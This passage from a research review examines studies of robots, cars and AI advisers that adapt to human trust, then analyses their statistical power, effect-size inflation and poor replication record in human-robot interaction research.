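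Srinivasan and Thomason raise the same issue about the tool that Bhatt and colleagues built to learn which kind of support suits each person. For each new question, one version of the tool looks at the person's past answers to similar questions and usually picks the kind of support with which they were wrong least often. This assumes that a person always responds to a given kind of support in the same way, although their trust in it changes as they watch it succeed and fail.

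The tool has a practical advantage over trust-based designs because it learns directly from results and does not need to estimate a person's beliefs. In simulations based on real participants, it led to 8 excess errors per 100 images when people's strengths differed, compared with 15 under a majority policy. It made no difference when every kind of support worked equally well. When real people answered quiz questions, the tool often learned to hide the language model's answers in mathematics, particularly from people who were good at the subject. Mathematics was the only one of the four topics where the model did poorly, so a fixed rule to hide its answers there would probably have gained much of the same benefit.

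### Adapting to how much people like to think

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) ran the largest experiments on adaptive advice, reported in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They adapted help to participants' need for cognition, a personality trait meaning how much someone enjoys mental effort. Participants chose the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person. The program could offer a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, help on request, or nothing.

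The researchers collected about 3,400 decisions from 142 people and used them to find the best of four kinds of help for each of 64 situations, defined by the person's trait and knowledge, the topic, and whether the AI was right. When the goal is accuracy, this amounts to a lookup table that lists, for each situation, the kind of help after which people were most often correct. Each combination of situation and help has about 13 decisions on average.

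In two experiments with 316 and 964 new participants, the accuracy policy beat an always-on recommendation with an explanation, both for people high in need for cognition (those who like mental effort) and for people low in it. In the larger experiment, it also beat constant explanations without a recommendation and a random mix of help. People high in need for cognition reached 75% accuracy in the first experiment, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI. In the second, people low in need for cognition reached 77%, compared with 73% for the AI. This is one of the few adaptive gains in this literature that has appeared twice, although the same team ran both experiments.

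Adapting to personality probably contributed little to the gain. The accuracy policies for people low and high in need for cognition did not differ significantly (p = 0.10). Both mostly showed a recommendation or an explanation when the AI was right and withheld help when it was wrong. The main difference was that when the AI was wrong, the policy for people low in need for cognition sometimes offered help on request. They opened it only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, so offering it was nearly the same as giving no help.

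The program could withhold bad advice because the researchers had told it which advice was bad. A news article from Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, describes the system as taking account of "how confident the AI model is". In the experiments, that confidence perfectly indicated whether the AI was right. Someone who was right 59% of the time without advice and followed all the advice they saw would score about 88% if the program showed all the good advice and none of the bad.

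Personality mattered more when the aim was to teach people. The learning policies differed between people high and low in need for cognition (p = 0.002), and those low in it got explanations without recommendations more often. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy (p = 0.02), but not more than with the always-on recommendation. The second experiment had 15 practice questions instead of 21, and the learning policy had no significant advantage over any other.

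## Driving, factory work and use outside the laboratory

Like the robot supervisors in earlier sections, drivers of partly automated cars can leave the machine alone or take over. At Level 2 of driving automation, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. At Level 3, the driver can look away but must take over when the car signals. A driver who trusts either kind of car too much may crash, and one who trusts it too little gets little benefit from the automation.

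Much of the research on trust in driving estimates drivers' trust without testing whether a car should act on the estimate. Tests of cars that adapt to drivers' trust have given mixed results, and one of the clearest gains came from a car that didn't respond to individual drivers.

### A route planned around trust

In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021) used a trust-POMDP like the table-clearing robot's to choose a car's route. On the way, the car could meet a pedestrian crossing the road, an obstacle in its lane or an oncoming truck in the next lane. To learn how trust changes, the researchers showed 100 online participants videos of nine such incidents. For each one, participants said whether they would take over, then rated their trust on Muir's questionnaire.

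These data link trust to takeovers more clearly than the table-clearing data linked trust to interventions. A model that included trust had a log-likelihood of −359.37, compared with −446.83 for one without it. Averaged over 900 decisions, these correspond to probabilities of about 67% and 61% for a typical choice. However, the model without trust assumed that everyone had the same belief about each kind of incident. Part of the gap may therefore reflect lasting differences between cautious and relaxed people rather than changes in trust during the drive, which a planner needs in order to build trust.

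The researchers then computed one route with each model. The team earns the points only if the driver leaves the car alone, because the researchers wanted people to be free to read or use their phones.

| Part of the drive | Route planned with trust | Route planned without trust |
|---|---|---|
| First | Oncoming truck (1) | Pedestrian (3) |
| Second | Empty road (5) | Empty road (5) |
| Third | Obstacle (2) | Obstacle (2) |
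| Fourth | Pedestrian (3) | Oncoming truck (1) |

The two routes differ only in the order of the truck and the pedestrian. As in the table-clearing game, order doesn't matter to a planner that assumes trust never changes, and here there was no discount on later rewards to break the tie. The trust-free model could therefore have picked either route, but the comparison group got the one with the hardest incident first.

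Twenty-two people drove in a simulator that tilts and rotates, 11 on each route. Those on the trust-based route scored higher (F(1,20) = 9.14), an effect size of about d = 1.3. Nobody took over for the truck, so everyone earned at least 6 of the 11 possible points. The groups' scores differed only because people on the trust-based route took over less often for the obstacle and the pedestrian.

The car followed its planned route whatever the driver did. Participants reported their trust with buttons on the steering wheel, but the car did not use these reports. The experiment therefore tested a fixed order, planned in advance for an average person. This comes close to the comparison missing from the table-clearing experiments. The easy-first order produced a large gain without any live estimate of trust.

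Like the table-clearing robot, the car never failed, so the score can't show whether the trust-based route made people complacent. Reported trust also didn't rise steadily with the car's successes. On the trust-based route, trust rose as the car passed the truck and drove along the empty road, then fell at the obstacle and again at the pedestrian, although the car handled both.

### Changing what the car shows, tells or does

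A car can also adapt the information it gives. In *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation*, Akash, Jain and Misu (2020) drew colored boxes around the cars and pedestrians at some intersections in a simulated city. They recorded when 16 people took over and where they looked, then fit a model with low and high levels of trust and workload to data from the ten people with complete eye tracking. Trust in this model is almost the same as reliance, as in the reconnaissance aid that Akash had helped to build, because the model's low-trust drivers always take over and its high-trust drivers hardly ever do.

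The researchers then computed when the car should show the boxes. Their planner gains a point when trust matches the car's reliability and loses one when it doesn't. They measured reliability by how far before the stop line the car halted. Less than 5 meters counted as low and more than 15 meters as high, so a car that stopped safely 4 meters before the line was rated as having low reliability. Rewards lose almost two-thirds of their value with each second of delay, so a display's effect on trust later in the drive has little influence on the planner's choices.

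The resulting policy always shows the boxes when the car stops late. This is hard to explain, because in the fitted model the boxes keep trust high in that situation, and the planner loses a point for high trust there. Akash and colleagues explain that the boxes help the driver make an informed decision, which seems sensible, but the planner gets no reward for informed decisions. They left testing the policy on drivers to future work, so the study shows how a car might adapt without showing that adapting helps.

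Azevedo-Sa et al. (2020) developed a system for Level 3 cars that identifies when a driver trusts the car too much or too little and changes the style of its messages to warn or encourage the driver. They report that it moved trust in the intended direction in both cases and cut the average time drivers spent with miscalibrated trust by about 40%.

This is a real test of adaptation, and a car that can both raise and lower trust is more useful than one that can only raise it. But the 40% improvement is in trust calibration, and any safety gain would depend on what drivers did as a result. A driver who would have over-trusted the car for ten minutes would now do so for six, which would change the outcome of the drive only if something went wrong in the other four.

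Three master's theses at the University of Twente tested a simpler approach, in which the car's speed followed the driver's trust. People who started with low trust rode in a simulated car and reported their trust on a slider during the ride. Hörsting (2022), in *Adapting Automated Vehicle Behavior to User Trust*, could not confirm that trust rose more with adaptive speed than in two control groups. Kowalski (2023), in *Adapting Automated Vehicle Behavior*, found no difference from a fixed-speed group, whose data came from an earlier experiment. Boyko (2024), in *An Approach to Adapting Automated Vehicle Behaviour to Real-Time User Trust*, divided 45 people among one adaptive and two control groups. Trust rose significantly in all three, but the groups did not differ in trust ratings or in skin conductance, a bodily sign of arousal.

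The null result came up three times, which makes it more credible, but the experiments were small. With 15 people in a group, a study is likely to miss any difference smaller than about one standard deviation. The theses also tested whether trust went up, which is a different goal from calibration. Xu's robots, described earlier, also slowed down when trust fell, and Xu reported gains in efficiency. Similar gains might occur in a car without showing up in trust ratings.

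### Estimating a driver's trust

Other driving studies only estimate trust. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022) uses physiological signals and machine learning to track trust from moment to moment. It reports good predictions but concludes that they need to improve before a real car could use them.

More recently, *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025) covers predicting whether drivers will rely on the automation, and *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (2026) covers estimating drivers' mental state in Level 3 driving. Adapting to individuals requires better estimates, but better estimates aren't evidence that adapting is worthwhile.

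### Sharing assembly work

In a factory, trust could affect how a worker and a robot divide the job. Rahman and Wang (2018) studied assembly in which the two share subtasks according to their trust in each other. The robot's "trust" has to be an estimate of how well the worker is doing, based for example on speed and mistakes.

This makes it harder to say what causes a gain. Suppose a worker gets tired and starts to misplace one screw in ten. A robot that detects the mistakes and takes over the screws will help, however much the worker trusts it. If the comparison robot responds to neither trust nor mistakes, it will do worse for reasons that may have nothing to do with trust. A fair test of trust adaptation would compare the mutual-trust robot with one that shifts work according to the worker's performance alone.

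Assembly is in one way a better setting than driving for testing adaptation to trust, because workers repeat the same few operations many times a shift, so a robot can collect plenty of evidence about when they accept its help. But the repetition could also cause a worker's trust to settle within the first few days, leaving the robot little to adapt to until something breaks or a new person joins the line.

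### A mock rescue with two rovers

Laboratory studies usually give a robot a clear signal of trust, such as a button press or a rating. Two studies in less controlled settings, neither of which tests trust adaptation, show how such signals can be misleading.

In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024) recruited 22 people at a creative venue in Bristol, most of them passers-by, along with a police officer and a firefighter. Each participant searched a large room for gas leaks with two wheeled rovers. Participants earned one point for scanning a safe valve and five for scanning a damaged one, but they got the five only if they called a rover over and waited while it scanned the valve too. They thought the rovers were autonomous, but two experimenters were driving them remotely.

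For half the participants, the rovers stopped answering calls for three minutes. Afterward, these participants trusted the rovers significantly less than the other half did. They sent the rovers about 35 messages, compared with 12, and took 8 minutes 28 seconds, compared with 6 minutes 15 seconds. But they completed nearly as many joint scans (4.4 compared with 4.9), because they went back to the damaged valves once the rovers were working again. A robot that estimated trust from how much people used it would have detected little change, since people had no other way to earn the points for those scans.

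Among the people whose rovers stopped answering, some suspected a signal fault or thought the rover was busy, and others called it rude or selfish. After the silence ended, most people thought trust could recover with proper communication, but one said, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." An apology that suits someone who suspects a fault might annoy someone who thinks the rover ignored them on purpose, even if both give the same trust rating.

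People's movements were also hard to interpret as a sign of trust. Participants stayed closer to the blue rover and completed more joint scans with it, but most started out counterclockwise, the direction the blue rover took, and many said they called whichever rover was nearer. Some thought one rover was much faster, although the two had identical hardware.

### A talking robot without a hidden operator

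*Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 29 people solved a mystery with a small robot that ran the whole conversation itself, with no hidden operator. One version of the robot answered questions and checked in after long silences. The other also offered encouragement, hints and sympathy according to the mood and difficulty it detected, so it adapted to people's inferred emotions rather than their trust.

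In five sessions, the robot failed to understand more than 60% of the exchanges. The researchers left these sessions out of their main analysis, reported below.

| | Neutral robot (10 people) | Responsive robot (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, industrial robot scale (0–100) | 39 | 67 |
| Trust, general robot scale (0–100) | 59 | 77 |
| Overall task accuracy | 60% | 66% |
| Found the culprit, which required the robot's help | 3 people | 9 people |

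Both differences in trust are significant, but neither difference in performance is (p = 0.47 overall and p = 0.10 for the culprit). Trust also rose without a clear gain in performance in the reconnaissance missions. Given the culprit result, a larger study might find a gain where the robot's help is essential.

With all 29 people included, the estimated gain fell from about 15 points to 7 on the industrial scale and from 13 to 7 on the general one. Both 95% intervals then included zero. Heron and Lau argue that a robot that can't understand people can't adapt to them, so the failed sessions weren't a fair test of the policy. That is a good reason to report the main analysis, but a company that puts such a robot in a hospital lobby will have failed conversations too. Even in the sessions kept for the main analysis, speech broke down in nearly a quarter of the exchanges.

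It is also unclear how much the responsive robot adapted. It encouraged people roughly 12 times per session (in 36% of about 33 exchanges), but detected frustration less than once and engagement about 3.5 times. Most of the encouragement was probably a friendly manner that everyone received. The responsive robot also gave helpful guidance more often (84% of exchanges compared with 68%), which could raise trust by itself. A control robot that was equally warm and helpful regardless of the person's mood would help to separate these explanations.

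### Why field tests are difficult

The studies above show that trust can be estimated in a simulator, but not that adaptation helps people in daily use. Daily use is harder to study partly because researchers program the car's true ability into a simulator, while nobody knows exactly how likely a car on a public road is to mishandle the next junction.

Trust is also hard to check. Kowalski found that slider ratings agreed closely with spoken ones, which shows that people used the slider as intended. But both are self-reports, so they can be wrong in the same way. Researchers can measure physiological signals and takeovers without asking people questions, but they usually have to check these measures against self-reports.

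Failures are also rare. Suppose a car makes a mistake that the driver must catch once every 10,000 kilometers, drivers miss 10% of these mistakes, and trust-aware warnings cut that to 5%. Each group would need about 430 mistakes, or 4.3 million kilometers, for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That is about 290 people per group each driving 15,000 kilometers in a year. A carmaker could organize this more easily than a university laboratory. But drivers would miss about 65 mistakes across both groups, and any of them could cause a crash.

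Simulators get around this by packing several incidents into one drive, which may also keep people more alert than an uneventful commute would. Ethical limits also affect what simulators can show. Sheng and colleagues left crashes and near-crashes out of their videos because of ethics board restrictions, so they had no data for modelling how trust falls after a failure.

Liability limits the designs that researchers can use on real roads. If a car gives fewer warnings to a driver it classifies as well calibrated, and the driver then misses a hazard, the manufacturer has to justify treating that driver differently. It would be even harder to defend a yoked control, which deliberately gives people warnings timed for someone else, or a car that fails on purpose in order to lower a driver's trust. Akash and colleagues varied the display partly because changing how a safety-critical system behaves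 means guaranteeing its safety under every variation.

People's trust also changes as they get used to a system. *Inferring Takeover and Trust in SAE Level 2 Automated Vehicles* studied simulated drives a week apart and found that trust changed differently in the two sessions, though a single model might cover both. Boyko's participants became more trusting after 15 minutes, whether or not the car adapted. In a trial lasting months, the benefit of adaptation might be largest in the first few weeks and then fade. It could return after a software update that changes the car's ability overnight but leaves the driver's trust unchanged.

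## Statistical strength and replication across the studies

Most experiments with people report some gain from adaptation, but many had small groups and few test adaptation by itself. The table compares the main experiments. The signal is the information the system adapted to. A design isolates adaptation if the comparison system differs only in not responding to the individual person.

| Study | People analyzed | Session | Compared with | Signal | Main outcome and result | Isolates adaptation? |
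|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, online | 201 | 5 turns | Trust-blind robot | Trust, inferred | Task score: higher | No |
| Chen and colleagues, real robot | 20 | 5 turns | Trust-blind robot | Trust, inferred | Task score: higher | No |
| Zhang and Soh | 65 | Up to 4 handovers | Trust-blind robot | Trust, inferred | Task score: higher | No |
| Zahedi and Sreedharan | About 52 | 10 rounds | Two fixed robots, one random | Trust, reported | Total cost: lower than one fixed robot | No |
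| Mangalindan and colleagues | 18 | 80 objects | Trust-blind robot | Trust, inferred | Median score: 84 against 69 | Partly |
| Mangalindan and Srivastava | 5 | 60 objects | Trust-blind robot | Trust and attention, inferred | Median score: 65.75 against 57 | No |
| Bhat and Shi, Experiment 1 | 30 | Three 40-site missions | Two robots with fixed priorities | Priorities, inferred | Trust and performance: no gain | No |
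| Bhat and Shi, Experiment 2 | 24 | Three 40-site missions | Two robots with fixed priorities | Priorities, inferred | Trust: higher. Performance: unclear | No |
| Akash and colleagues | 197 | 45 buildings | Fixed displays | Trust and workload, inferred | Decisions and speed: between those of the fixed displays | No |
| Natarajan and colleagues | 25 | Games with each robot | Fixed rule | Compliance, inferred | Score and trust: higher | No |
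| Okamura and Yamada | 116 | 22 inspections | No warning | Reliance, observed | Sensitivity: higher with one of four warnings | No |
| Fukuchi and Yamada | 203 | 60 images | Randomly timed cues | Reliance, predicted | Match of reliance to ability: held up better with few cues | Partly |
| Srinivasan and Thomason | 20 or 30 per group | 30 problems | No explanations, or constant ones | Trust, reported | Accuracy at low or high trust: higher | Partly |
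| Swaroop and colleagues | 526 | 20 minutes | Constant, random or mismatched help | Over-reliance, inferred | Accuracy: no overall gain | Yes, but not to trust |
| Buçinca and colleagues | 316, then 964 | 21 or 15 practice questions | Constant advice | Personality, reported | Accuracy: higher both times | No |
| Sheng and colleagues | 22 | One simulated drive | Route in a different order | None during the drive | Score: higher | No |
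| Boyko | 45 | 15 minutes | Two control groups | Trust, reported | Trust: no difference | Partly |

Seven of the 17 rows cover 30 people or fewer. Participants spent minutes or hours with these systems, never weeks.

Four of the experiments compared task scores between separate groups and report an F statistic, which is enough to calculate d. The last column of the next table gives the 95% interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.

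| Experiment | People | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table clearing, real robot | 20 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Driving route | 22 | 1.3 | 0.4 to 2.2 |
| Kitchen utensils | 65 | 0.5 | 0.0 to 1.0 |
| Table clearing, online | 201 | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.7 |

Experiments with more participants found smaller effects. With four experiments on different tasks, this could be a coincidence, but small samples also tend to produce this pattern for a statistical reason.

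### What ten people per group can detect

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will find a significant difference when a real one exists. It rises with the effect size and the number of participants. The two table-clearing experiments are a good example because they used the same game and the same two robots but very different numbers of participants.

With two groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ people, the F statistic converts to d like this:

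$$d = \sqrt{F}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

In the online experiment, F was 7.81 with groups of 101 and 100, which gives an effect size of d = 0.39 (2.79 × 0.141). In the experiment with the real robot, F was 11.22 with ten people per group, which gives d = 1.50 (3.35 × 0.447).

The standard error of d, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one run of the experiment to the next, is approximately

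$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}+\frac{d^2}{2(n_1+n_2)}}$$

For the real robot, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.2 + 0.056}$, or about 0.51. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.5 to 2.5, so the true effect could be anywhere from medium to very large.

Now suppose the online figure of 0.39 is the true effect in both settings. With ten people per group, a result is significant at the 0.05 level only if the square root of F is above 2.10, which requires an observed d of at least 2.10 × 0.447, or 0.94. Observed values would vary around 0.39 with a standard error of about 0.45, so a normal approximation puts roughly 11% of them above 0.94. A more exact calculation, which accounts for estimating the spread of scores from the same 20 people, gives 13%. An experiment of this size would miss the effect about seven times out of eight.

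The usual target for power is 80%. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

Here 1.96 is how many standard errors above zero the observed difference must be, and 0.84 is the extra margin that puts 80% of the bell curve beyond that threshold. For a d of 0.39, a study needs about 104 participants per group, close to the number Chen's team had online. It needs about 25 per group for a d of 0.8 and about 400 for a d of 0.2.

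### Why small significant studies overstate effects

If 100 laboratories each ran the real-robot experiment with ten people per group, and the true d were 0.39, about 13 would get a significant result. Each of those 13 would have observed a d of at least 0.94, because nothing smaller is significant with so few people. Their average d would be about 1.2, so if only those 13 published, readers would think the effect was about three times its true size.

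The winner's curse, the tendency of statistically significant results from small studies to overestimate the true effect, can occur without any misconduct. *Crisis Ahead?* (Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara, 2022) discusses it in a review of whether user studies in human-robot interaction would replicate. Journals make the problem worse by preferring positive results, and the review cites an analysis of studies on personality and robots that found hints of such a bias.

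Chance does not easily explain the real-robot result, though. If the true d were 0.39, a result of 1.5 or more would occur only about 2% of the time. The effect may well be larger for people standing next to a real arm than for people watching videos. The precision-weighted average of the two experiments is a d of about 0.48, close to the online result because that experiment gets more than 12 times the weight.

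The difference affects how many people a replication needs. If the true d is 1.5, nine people per group are enough for 80% power. If it is 0.48, a replication with nine per group would succeed about one time in six, and a failure caused by the small sample would look like evidence against the original result.

### Testing adaptation itself needs more people

These calculations are for comparisons between an adaptive system and a fairly weak alternative. The difference between an adaptive system and the best fixed policy is likely to be much smaller.

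In the grocery-shelf experiment, the payoffs meant that the trust-aware robot could be expected to outscore the trust-blind robot by at most 5 points. Chance variation in how often the robot fails gives the difference between a participant's scores with the two robots a standard deviation of about 21 points. Detecting a 5-point gain with 80% power would take about 140 participants, and the experiment had 18.

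Srinivasan and Thomason's adviser probably improved accuracy by 1 or 2 percentage points over a whole session of 30 problems. If someone has a 70% chance of getting each problem right, their session score varies by about 8 points from chance alone. The lay groups had 30 people each, but detecting a 2-point gain would take at least 275 people per group, and detecting a 1-point gain would take about 1,100.

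For the table-clearing game, nobody knows how much better the adaptive robot would do than one that always takes the bottles first. If the effect size were d = 0.1, which seems generous given how the game works, a study would need about 1,600 people per group to detect it.

Testing many outcomes causes the opposite problem, which is significant results where there is no effect. *Crisis Ahead?* points out that five independent tests at the 0.05 level have a $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%, chance of at least one false positive when there is no effect. Bhat and Shi tested seven outcomes in their first experiment and found one significant difference, a lower willingness to rely on the adaptive robot in future. With seven independent tests, that chance is 30%. Their outcomes overlap, so the real figure is lower, but the finding could easily be a fluke. The trust gains in their second experiment are much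 less likely to be flukes, since most of the p-values are below 0.001.

Testing the data halfway through a study and again at the end also raises the false-positive rate, from 5% to about 8% unless researchers correct for it. In the 12-person pilot, Bhat and colleagues reported one comparison at p = 0.057 and wrote that it could reach significance with more data, which they were already collecting. If the second experiment included the pilot's participants, correcting for the earlier test would not have changed its main conclusions.

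### The replication record in human-robot research

Gunes, Broz and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish three ways of running a study again. To "repeat" it is to keep everything the same, including the team, the location and the sample size. To "replicate" it is to change something minor, such as the team or the participants, and to "reproduce" it is to make larger changes. The field's main conference invited such work in 2020, and they report that the submissions included several useful replications and reproductions but too few repeat studies.

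A large collaboration tried to replicate 100 published effects in psychology and succeeded with 39. Leichtmann and colleagues argue that research on people and robots has the same weaknesses as psychology, including vague theories, untested questionnaires and small samples. In meta-analyses, the median sample was 29 people for studies of children's trust in robots, 22 for studies of robot design for the workplace, and 21 for studies of the uncanny valley, the unease people feel about robots that look almost human. A study comparing two groups of about 15 people each has 80% power only for effects of about d = 1 or larger, but the meta-analyses mostly found small to moderate effects.

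The most relevant replication so far concerns trust itself. Ullman, Aladia and Malle came to doubt their own published study of trust in robots because it had only 42 participants. They repeated it with a different robot and 140 people, then with the original robot and 200 people, and then online with 396 people. All three attempts failed to reproduce most of the original results, and the researchers concluded that their main finding had been a false positive. None of these studies tested an adaptive robot, so they provide no direct evidence about trust-aware adaptation. But the original study had more participants than seven of the experiments in the table at the start of this section.

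Other replication attempts have had mixed results. Earlier work had found that people give a computer more flattering answers about itself, but a study with 107 people detected no significant effect of this kind with a robot. A team working in Germany, the United States and Mexico did reproduce the joint Simon effect, in which sharing a simple button-pressing task with a partner changes how quickly people respond, using a robot as the partner. The team also wanted to test how people's impressions of the robot mattered, but lost the data at two of the three sites.

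Replication is harder with robots than in psychology. Many robots are expensive or one of a kind, and their software is often unavailable. Gunes and colleagues cite a check of 800 papers from a 2017 robotics conference, in which 16 referred to source code that could be made to run. The code from only one of those 16 ran without extensive extra work.

*Towards Conducting Non-Trivial, Multi-Site Replication Studies of Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2024), a workshop at IEEE RO-MAN, described the size of the field's replication problem as still unknown. No large multi-site replication of a trust-adaptive system appears to exist, but researchers are still proposing new designs. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) presents a framework for measuring trust during a mission and adapting the robot to keep trust at the level the situation requires, and lists issues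 for further investigation.

Research on AI advice has similar problems. Collins, in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, says he has read hundreds of papers in the area while working on AI for financial decisions, and found that researchers work as if psychology's replication crisis had never happened. That is one reader's opinion, but the review by Raees and Papangelis gives some reason for caution. Among the 22 experiments they examined, attempts to improve people's reliance on AI helped in seven, did harm in five and had no explicit effect in six.

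A count like this can mislead when the experiments are small. If an intervention works but each experiment has only 30% power, about seven in ten experiments will find no significant effect. Low power is a less likely explanation for the five harmful results, because a helpful intervention should rarely appear harmful. Most likely the interventions differ, and some are bad. Only two of the 22 experiments used experts in the subject or experienced AI users, so the review provides even less evidence about how professionals would react.

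### Which gains have independent teams found again?

A second result supports the first most strongly when an independent team runs the same task with the same comparison. A repeat by the original team guards against luck, but it may also repeat mistakes in the software, scoring or analysis. A similar result on another task suggests that the idea works more widely, but a different result could mean either that the first was wrong or that the effect depends on the task.

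No independent team appears to have rerun any of the trust-adaptation experiments with people. The other two kinds of support are more common.

| Gain | Same team again | Other teams, other tasks | Results against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer interventions | Chen and colleagues, online and in the laboratory | Sheng and colleagues, with a fixed route | None clear |
| Higher task score | Chen and colleagues; Mangalindan and colleagues | Sheng and colleagues; Natarajan and colleagues | Bhat and Shi, two experiments |
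| Better accuracy | Srinivasan and Thomason; Buçinca and colleagues | Okamura and Yamada, not significant | Swaroop and colleagues, overall |
| Less over-reliance | Okamura and Yamada; Srinivasan and Thomason | These two teams support each other | Swaroop and colleagues, for some people |
| Higher trust | Mangalindan and colleagues; possibly Bhat and colleagues | Zahedi and Sreedharan; Natarajan and colleagues | Chen and colleagues; Bhat and Shi, Experiment 1; three theses on driving |

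Chen's team found fewer interventions in both of its experiments, and Sheng's team found fewer among drivers. Sheng's car followed a fixed route, so the agreement between the two teams is stronger evidence for starting with easy jobs than for estimating trust. Mangalindan and Srivastava also counted fewer interruptions, but only five people took part.

A higher task score is the gain that most teams have reported. Chen's, Mangalindan's, Sheng's and Natarajan's groups all found it, as did Zhang and Soh, who share a researcher with Chen's team. Mangalindan's group found it again when they paid participants a score-based bonus. In each case, something else could explain at least part of the gain, such as the order of jobs or a planner that looked further ahead, so the agreement among teams does not settle whether the trust estimate was responsible. The differences in Bhat and Shi's two experiments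 go in opposite directions, and neither is significant.

Buçinca and colleagues have the best replication of an accuracy gain by a single team, because their second experiment was about three times the size of the first. But adapting to personality probably contributed little to that gain. Srinivasan and Thomason found accuracy gains with lay people and doctors, though their experiments probably shared comparison groups. Okamura and Yamada's accuracy gain was not statistically significant, and Swaroop and colleagues found no overall gain from personalized help.

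Two independent teams report that adapting to trust reduced over-reliance, Okamura and Yamada with a written warning and Srinivasan and Thomason with counter-explanations. The written warning appeared to work again in Okamura and Yamada's second experiment. The agreement between the teams is encouraging, but neither used a yoked control, and Perkins and colleagues saw acceptance of a robot's findings drop after a message that everyone received. Several kinds of warning seem to reduce reliance, at least for a while, but it is less clear that they need to be adapted to the individual. Personalized help can also increase over-reliance, as it did for some of the people Swaroop and colleagues tested.

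The results on whether adaptation raises trust are the most mixed. Zahedi et al., Mangalindan et al. and Natarajan et al. found higher trust ratings with adaptive robots. In the reconnaissance missions, adaptation raised trust only when the robot's starting guess was poor. The later chapter by Bhat et al. covers the same participants, so it adds no new evidence. Chen et al. found no clear difference, and neither did the three theses on adaptive driving speed, whose samples were too small to rule out a moderate one.

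Later papers can make a result look better established than it is. Warmsley and colleagues summarize earlier work as showing that adaptive cues for over-trust and under-trust improved trust and team performance. But only one of the four cues in the first pothole experiment clearly helped. A reader who sees the summary in several papers might mistake it for several confirmations.

### Preregistration and shared materials

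Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan before collecting data. It prevents researchers from choosing, even unconsciously, the analysis that gives the best result. Leichtmann and colleagues found few preregistered studies in human-robot interaction, although the number had been rising for three years.

The papers by Chen and colleagues and by Bhat and Shi describe no preregistered plan. For Zahedi and Sreedharan, a plan would have shown whether the team decided before or after seeing the results to exclude people who rarely monitored the robot, and which tests of trust they meant to rely on. They tested whether people trusted the adaptive robot more than the always-surprising one in the last round, the last two rounds and the last three, and the three results agree. Another analysis of the same data, which tested whether trust changed differently over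 time with the two robots, was not significant (p = 0.096).

Some teams have shared their materials. Zahedi and colleagues published details of their tasks and planning problems in a supplement, and Raees and Papangelis put their review protocol and coding in a public repository. Zhang and Soh ran their simulations with the original table-clearing code.

Many of these experiments also run in a web browser, so an independent team could repeat them without owning a robot. Rerunning the online table-clearing game with three groups of 400 people, including one whose robot always took the bottles first, would cost about $1,200 in payments to participants at the original fee of $1 each. That sample would detect a d of 0.2 between any two of the robots with about 80% power.
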